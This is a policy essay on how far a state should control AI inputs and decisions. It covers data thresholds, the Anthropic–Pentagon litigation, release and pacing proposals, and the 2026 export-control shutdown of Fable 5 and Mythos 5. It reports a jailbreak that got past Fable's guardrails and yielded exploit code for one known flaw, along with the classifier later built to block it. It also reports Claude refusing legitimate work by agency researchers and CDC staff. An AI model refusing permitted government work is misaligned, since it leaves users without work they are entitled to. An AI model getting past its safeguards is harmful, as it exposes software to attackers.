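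The rule applies only above certain amounts. The genetic, biometric and location thresholds below come from the legal text in CustomsMobile's *§ 202.205*, the health and financial ones from Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*, and the last from Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”*.

| Type of data | Threshold for "bulk" |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
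| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or retina scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Identifiers, such as names with Social Security numbers | 100,000 people |

A seller can't get around the limits by splitting a sale into small batches, because the rule adds up all transfers between the same two parties over twelve months. The limits also apply to data that has been encrypted or had names removed. The low threshold for genomes makes sense, since people can change a bank account but not their DNA, and a genome also reveals something about relatives. The rule is a good example of controlling one part of AI, because it specifies the data, the amount and the recipient, and doesn't stop an American hospital from training a diagnostic model on its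 own records. But it can't recover data that foreign governments have already bought or stolen.

Hazardous biological data could do the most damage. Much of it is already public, including the genomes of many dangerous viruses, and vaccine researchers need it. Control makes the most sense for new experimental results that show which changes help a virus spread or escape immunity, because neither a terrorist nor an AI model could easily get these elsewhere. In 2026 biosecurity researchers proposed graded access, which would leave most biological data open and restrict a small, especially dangerous part to vetted users.

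Developers can also leave such material out of training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch after filtering out text about dangerous biology. The models did about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about biological threats. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering does little against a user who already has the right documents. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion weights, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing information from the biology it did know.

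Governments have almost no security reason to restrict ordinary text, images and code. Rivals already have copies of most of what is on the public internet, and a government that tried to withhold the rest would have to interfere with publishing. The logs of conversations with frontier models that some developers buy are a partial exception, because a model trained on them can acquire some of the frontier model's abilities.

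The table applies the five questions to each input, with distillation listed separately from the theft of weights.

| Input | Gravity of harm | Added danger | Separable from civilian use? | How long can anyone withhold it? | Cost of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model weights | Depends on the model's worst ability | High until others catch up | Yes, if customers use the model remotely | Probably months | Moderate, mostly for developers |
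| Model answers used for distillation | Similar, if the copy is good | Disputed | Only by customer | Briefly | High if honest customers suffer |
| Large clusters of chips | High, but indirect | High | By amount and customer | Probably years | High for sellers and some allies |
| Training methods | Indirect | Occasionally high | Hardly | Usually months | High if staff need clearances |
| Classified military data | High | High | Yes | Often years | Low |
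| Bulk personal data | Moderate to high | Moderate, as much has already leaked | By buyer and amount | Uncertain | Moderate |
| Hazardous biological data | Extreme | High if new, low if public | Partly | Possibly years, if new | Moderate, mostly for scientists |
| Ordinary text, images and code | Low | Almost none | No | Hardly at all | Very high |

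## Which decisions about AI belong to the state?

A government can guard dangerous capabilities and scarce inputs and still leave most decisions about AI to others. Controlling AI involves many different decisions, though people often argue about it as a single question. Whether a drone may fire without a person's approval, for example, has little in common with how a chatbot should answer a teenager. The table lists five decisions as they stood in the United States in December 2026.

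| Decision | Who makes it now | Who else claims a say, and why |
|---|---|---|
| How the military uses a model | The Pentagon, within the law and its contracts | Suppliers, who know where their models fail and object to some uses |
| Whether to release a model | The developer, officially | Security agencies, because of hacking and weapons |
| Whether to begin a risky training run | The developer | Supporters of federal regulation, because a model can do harm before release |
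| How fast AI may improve AI | The developer | Elected governments, because the effects reach everyone |
| Everyday product choices | Companies and customers, under ordinary law | State governments, to protect children and consumers |

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. By January 2026 their terms of use allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts, which neither side disputed. The Pentagon had seen no security risk in the limits, and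 while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, based the first on a judgement about the product, which he thought was not yet reliable enough for such warfare. His reason for the

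second concerned the law, because he argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No army would want to make that call during a battle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company may decline the government's business, but cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

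This is a good argument for finding another supplier, but the Pentagon went much further. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or force it to provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger or as indispensable. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Michael's four-page memorandum explaining the risk is dated three days later. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk on 3 March, and the next day Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here".

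### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. Lin also said the Pentagon could choose any supplier.

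The appeals court in Washington went the other way. In April it refused to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges thought financial harm to one company weighed less than having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

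The two rulings can both stand. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the appeals court did not dispute that the law in the California case requires a bad motive. It held that the other law, passed in 2018, does not. The dissenting judge thought both laws require one.

The courts also focused on different stages of a model's development and use. Lin considered a model that the military already has, which Anthropic cannot access or change. The appeals court worried about the training before delivery, when Anthropic teaches Claude to refuse certain tasks. It cited a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin's order mentions refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.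 The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but tests are unlikely to find every situation in which a model might refuse. That is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box".

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed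 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### From one contract to general policy

On 5 June, while both cases were under way, Trump made much of the Pentagon's position into policy for every agency that handles national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rests on four "pillars":

- Adoption: agencies should get the most advanced models quickly and remove unnecessary barriers to using them.
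- Adaptation: they should adjust commercial or open-source AI to their needs, buy from several suppliers, and build their own where commercial products won't do.
- Assurance: their AI must be reliable and controllable. No company may be able to block, disable or degrade a system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain responsible for following the law.

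As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with these policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, but the wording leaves some doubt. If the rule covers only remote switches and hidden updates, Anthropic already complied, according to Lin's findings. If a contract clause also counts as a way to "prevent use", Anthropic's two limits would break the rule. The memorandum doesn't define a "pattern of conduct" either, so a supplier can't tell how many times it may refuse.

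The ban on remote control is sensible, because no air force would buy a fighter that its manufacturer could ground from a distance. It is also narrow, applying only to systems used for national security. The Pentagon can be selective about its suppliers, since by May it had reached agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

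Amodei's point about surveillance is harder to dismiss, because a ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't cover surveillance that is lawful only because Congress never imagined AI. A supplier's terms of use are a poor remedy, since the Pentagon can switch to a supplier with looser terms, while Congress could change the law for every supplier. So the decision belongs to the state, but a good part of it belongs to Congress rather than the Pentagon.

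Governments can also limit themselves. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to check compliance, but it did not depend on what any supplier would allow. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its main directive on autonomous weapons, a revision that Crowell & Moring thought might radically change the American approach.

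### Who decides whether to release a model?

Officially, the developer decides whether to release a model. The executive order of June 2026 only invites companies to submit their models for review. But on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and approved of it.

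If this is right, the review is voluntary in name only. But VandeHei names no source for this claim and doesn't identify the models, the dates or the legal power that officials used. "Pulled back" could mean anything from a formal order to a phone call after which a company changed its mind. One case may be the suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models in June, which was public. VandeHei also names no source for the report that officials asked companies to pause work on codebreaking. Other parts of the article are better supported, such as the joint statement in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in some encryption.

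Secret rejections would be troubling even if every one was justified, since nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. The government had just spent half a year in court over its treatment of a company that criticised it.

Two companies have proposed doing this openly. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

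Anthropic's proposal of the same month was stronger. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would let a government agency block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's blueprint, notes that the evaluation would constrain companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. An understaffed CAISI would miss its deadlines, and companies would release their models anyway. Khan also thinks that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than the private assessors OpenAI wants CAISI to certify. Publishing the findings would still help, because a company that released a model against public advice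 would struggle to plead ignorance in court.

### Training runs and the speed of AI research

Developers in the United States don't need any agency's approval to start a training run. The usual argument for requiring approval is that a model can do damage before anyone releases it, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the Anthropic chief proposed five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes what they would require:

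- Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee.
- A powerful new model could not help build its successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more advanced.

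Together these would let the state stop a risky project at several points before release. OpenAI's blueprint says much less about this. It holds that democratic processes, rather than any single company or interest group, should decide the pace of AI. It would have CAISI develop ways to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development, and outside assessors would check companies' progress. A government that followed it would know more about the speed of AI research but would have no new power to change it.

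Amodei has started with his own company, Anthropic. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and would wait longer if not satisfied by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). It also adopted a waiting period before a new model can help improve the next, but Parekh (2026) points out in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that this lasts only 14 days.

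Suppose that a company needs four months to build each model and that any wait is added to that time. In two years it would finish six models with no wait, five with a 14-day wait, and three or four with the wait that Amodei wants in law. The real slowdown would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. Presumably Anthropic chose a short wait because its rivals had not promised to wait at all. The best reason for the state to set the pace is that a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, while most of the safety benefit goes to other people.

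David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies bending regulation to their own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Large laboratories can afford audits and embedded evaluators, but a smaller company might struggle to pay for them just as it reached the frontier. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and distillation, which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

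Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. A compulsory wait would most hurt the company with the best model, which is often Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and would not let compliance with a federal law shield companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite. The charge is stronger against OpenAI's blueprint, which would replace state laws on frontier risks with a federal one and have CAISI develop its measurements with the companies it measures. Khan warns that Congress might cancel the state laws years before the federal tests are ready.

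Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts they would bind an unwilling company, because a laboratory could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He adds that outside evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

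### Security agencies or a civilian regulator?

VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models. That may be true today, but partly because of how the government has spent its money. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI access to classified computers and have security agencies lend it staff and data. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own use for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and it may not be the best judge of who else should have one.

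Some parts of these decisions depend on secrets. Only people with clearances can check whether a model has worked out something classified about nuclear weapons, and intelligence agencies know best whether a laboratory could keep out foreign spies, or how far behind China is. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a different kind of judgement, similar to those civilian regulators make about drugs and aircraft. These regulators usually have to publish their rules, give reasons and face appeals. A civilian regulator advised by security agencies could therefore decide on releases, training runs and waiting periods. It would probably be slower in an emergency, which is an argument for letting officials impose a short halt that the regulator would then have to confirm or lift.

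### Everyday products

Hardly anyone argues that security agencies should decide how a chatbot talks to children, what it costs or whether it shows advertisements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Thezvi disagree about which civilian government, state or federal, should decide such matters. OpenAI would leave youth protection to the states, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would leave them child safety and consumer protection. Thezvi would accept federal rules that override the states on child safety, deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier risks.

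Security powers can still affect this area. Hegseth's February announcement would have stopped a company that sews army uniforms from using Claude for payroll. Lin found that the law in the California case did not give Hegseth that power, since it covers only supplies for certain sensitive military and intelligence systems. Within a week of Trump's order, the agencies that oversee housing finance and the stock market had also moved to drop Claude. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contractors' work for the military but does not bar the rest of the government from using it.

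## Can the law restrict only the dangerous parts?

In June 2026 the US government's attempt to contain one ability, hacking, led to a worldwide shutdown of two entire models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. The shutdown is the best test so far of whether existing American law can restrict a dangerous part of AI without restricting the rest.

### How two models disappeared

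On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected defenders in Project Glasswing and Fable 5 to the public. Uren (2026) explains in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that the two are the same underlying model with different guardrails. If a Fable user asked about hacking, chemistry, biology or distillation, the system passed the question to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic had therefore already tried to separate the dangerous abilities from the rest, but how well this worked depended on the guardrails.

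Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told the Treasury secretary that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's guardrails. Accounts of the next 24 hours conflict. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the government's evidence as verbal and the jailbreak as narrow, exposing a few minor, already known software flaws. The two sides also disagree about the release. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic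 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He mentioned a risk that foreign military intelligence might get the models, but did not describe the flaw. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including Americans in the United States, whom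 the order did not cover.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included roughly 100 American institutions. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable's users regained access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity, according to the German broadcaster DW. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

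Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable had written code to exploit only one of the flaws in Amazon's report. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. These are a company's tests of its own product, but the government has published nothing to contradict them.

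### From export law to a chatbot

Lutnick's order depended on several legal steps, some much firmer than others. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. One clause allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

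The act also sets out a process for interagency consultation and public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed it. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call.

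The department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that unprecedented.

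The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company in Ohio gives controlled chip designs to a French engineer in the next office, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule fits Anthropic's foreign employees fairly well, at least those who work directly with the model's weights. It is much less clear that the rule fits customers, who never see the weights.

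Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover a customer's use of a model, because the rule applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, which reveals neither the weights nor the model's design. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Its older advice that cloud computing is not an export supports the same conclusion, and Mayer Brown notes that three opinions giving this advice, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on the bureau's website. In January the House passed the bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and there would be little need for the bill if the bureau already had authority over remote access.

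The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to release. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software, which programmers write as source code and computers run in a translated form called object code. A skilled person can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The comparison may understate how well distillation works. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so it is a better reason to control bulk access than to bar foreign users, such as a Canadian accountant, from asking individual questions.

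Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was kinder to the government and called its authority "facially plausible". Rozenshtein separated three things that an order might control:

- The weights are the clearest case, but controlling them would affect only Anthropic's staff.
- The model's answers might count too, since the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks.
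- Use of the model as a whole is the weakest case, and Rozenshtein also doubted that it is an export.

The two analyses differ less than they seem to, because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess at its legal basis. The Harvard essay, written with access to the text, points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no controlled items that their answers might help someone build. A legal theory based on the models' answers would have supported a much narrower order. For example, Lutnick could have required a licence for giving foreigners working exploit code, but not for using Fable to translate their contracts. Instead he chose the broadest control, which has the weakest legal support.

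No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that it went beyond every statute that could support it. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. Legion might well have lost. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned that courts defer heavily to the government on national security, and noted that some commentators had been sure in March that the courts would strike down the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September.

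### Stopping the transfer first

The export lawyer Loveless puts the government's case well in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials think foreigners may be getting a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop the transfer at once and argue about the technical details later. Officials can reverse a shutdown, but nobody can take back an exploit that a foreign intelligence service has already copied. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, a jailbreak that worked on every kind of request would have given the public everything Anthropic was keeping for vetted defenders. The administration apparently had a second worry, since Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported fears that a Chinese group had got hold of Mythos.

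Anthropic replied that a narrow finding should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. No developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the same standard would stop every new release. The shutdown also affected people with no connection to hacking. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) mentions British hospitals and researchers who were using Fable when it was shut down, and expects careful foreign buyers to turn to Chinese open-weight models that Washington can't switch off.

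The government's argument justifies a halt of a few days. It weakens as officials get more time to examine the evidence, and weakens further if other models on the market can do the same thing, because then people can get the capability despite the restriction. Anthropic's tests don't rule out a worse, undiscovered flaw in Fable, but the same is true of every model, and the government did not restrict the others.

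The treatment of Mythos is even harder to justify. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. That would be a good reason to delay public access while defenders fix their software, but the order also took Mythos, one of their best tools for that work, away from defenders for two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

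Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration wanted Fable off the market for everyone and used export law because it knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. This fits Sacks's account that officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the product. If so, nationality had little to do with the danger, and the government wanted to recall a product, although no American law clearly lets it recall an AI model.

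### Other powers the government might have used

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, is mainly for getting things made and delivered. The government can require a company to accept its orders and fill them before anyone else's. President Biden also used the act in 2023 to make developers report large training runs. In June it might have helped to get Mythos to power companies sooner, but it is poorly suited to withdrawing Fable. Before using the act's priority powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and a chatbot that serves hundreds of millions of people is hard to describe as scarce.

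The International Emergency Economic Powers Act looks more promising, because it covers many kinds of dealings with foreigners, not just exports. The Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. The Act could support sanctions on a particular Chinese laboratory or a list of hostile countries, which would be much narrower than Lutnick's order. But it would not apply to an American criminal who used the same jailbreak.

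The act also has an exception, the Berman Amendment, for "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion argued that Fable and its answers qualify. Most judges would probably accept an essay on Roman history as informational material but might not accept working attack code, so the exception could protect a model's harmless answers better than its dangerous ones. Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic importance. The Supreme Court had used this doctrine in February to strike down tariffs that President Trump imposed under the same act.

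### A review agency with more than one remedy

Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, thinks the government had no trusted body to check Amazon's claim and no legal power to respond moderately. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), he proposes that Congress create both. A new agency, built around CAISI, would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If a serious threat appeared later, the agency could carry out a 72-hour emergency review and order temporary measures, which it would then have 30 days to justify in writing. The government would bear the burden of proof, courts could review the result, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. The remedy would depend on what the agency found.

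| What the agency finds | What it can require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch, and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditions on release, narrower access, more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

If Jassy had taken his report to this agency on Thursday 11 June, the agency would have had an answer by Sunday. If it had agreed with Anthropic, the company would have patched Fable while people kept using it. If it had agreed with Sacks, it could have restricted Fable's coding help, or Fable itself, until Anthropic fixed the problem. In either case, the defenders using Mythos could have kept it.

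The 30-day review before release would probably have changed less. Government and private testers had already spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards, and Amazon still found something they had missed. An agency might also struggle to classify a jailbreak correctly in 72 hours, given that Anthropic and the government took more than two weeks to settle the matter. Rasser answers that the agency would only be checking one specific claim about a model it had already studied. That seems reasonable for a reported flaw, but CAISI lacks the staff for it. It employs about 30 people and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year.

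Critics expect any such agency to fall under the influence of the companies it regulates. Rasser would give its leaders fixed terms, fund it with public money instead of industry fees, and use several competing outside evaluators. He also points out that the June order began with a private report from a competitor to a cabinet secretary. An agency might still fall under industry influence, but it would at least have to publish findings that others could challenge.

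The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes smaller changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI, under published criteria. Congress would see the evidence within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted less than three weeks. The written finding would have mattered more, because someone would have had to compare Fable with other models before cutting off its users.

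Maldonado would turn that comparison into a rule. Before restricting an American model that runs on its developer's servers, the government would have to show that open-weight or foreign systems don't already offer the same ability. If Anthropic's result for Kimi K2.7 is right, Lutnick could not have met this test. Maldonado would also have the government treat jailbreaks the way companies treat ordinary software flaws. It would tell the developer about the jailbreak in confidence, set a deadline for fixing it, and escalate only if the developer missed the deadline. Everyone would have kept access to Fable in the meantime. But attackers might find the same jailbreak before it is fixed, so the deadline should depend on how severe the flaw is. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a way to score severity by how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps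 with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

### Choosing between users

Tiered access already existed in June, because Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted partners. The government could have left that arrangement alone and dealt with Fable separately. It eventually approved something similar, but its list of approved users on 26 June contained only American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its other partners, some of them abroad. A foreign bank that runs the same software as an American one has the same flaws to fix. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a hospital or power company that relied on Mythos could lose it again without having done anything wrong.

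If Anthropic had been able to check identities, most Americans would have kept both models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* now advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. But such checks would have left a German teacher without Fable's help planning lessons, which has nothing to do with hacking. They would also have missed American criminals and the fraudulent accounts that distillers buy from resellers. The law also gives companies little guidance. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the "know your customer" rules that banks follow do not apply to AI companies.

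Identity checks make more sense for the few customers who want the dangerous ability. A security researcher who asks for help with exploits could prove who employs her, and the millions who never ask would not have to identify themselves. Even these limited checks put a lot of responsibility on the developer. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that controlling use instead of objects makes companies the gatekeepers, since they have to watch their customers and judge their intentions.

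Two House members, one from each party, later introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require frontier developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. Anthropic could already shut its models down, and did so within hours. It had no equally fast way to block one newly discovered misuse or exclude one group of users. A law requiring those abilities would have made more difference in June.

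## What happens to open publication and university research?

Fable's users lost access under the controls and regained it the day after Lutnick lifted them, but nobody can take a scientific result back from people who have read it. A government that wants to keep a result from its enemies therefore has to act before publication, and the United States has tried this in two fields. In nuclear weapons, Congress made the information itself secret. In cryptography, the science of protecting information with codes, officials tried several kinds of control, met stubborn resistance from universities and eventually left most research open. The choice between secrecy and openness came up again in 2026, when AI models found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

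### Information that is secret from birth

Nuclear information is secret without an official having to classify it, as is normally required. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It includes all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On a literal reading of the Act, it is secret even if a private citizen works it out from library books.

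In 1979 a small magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a journalist and anti-nuclear activist, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, and wanted to show that secrecy mainly stopped citizens from debating nuclear policy. The Department of Energy asked a court to stop publication. The Supreme Court had set a high bar for this eight years earlier, when it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not shown that the danger justified stopping them. Judge Robert Warren still granted a temporary injunction. He thought that stopping the article by mistake would seriously harm free speech, but that publishing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

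A researcher found reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library with information similar to that in *The Progressive*'s article, and in September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from an amateur who had worked out much of the design. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court decided whether Congress can make an idea secret from the moment someone has it.

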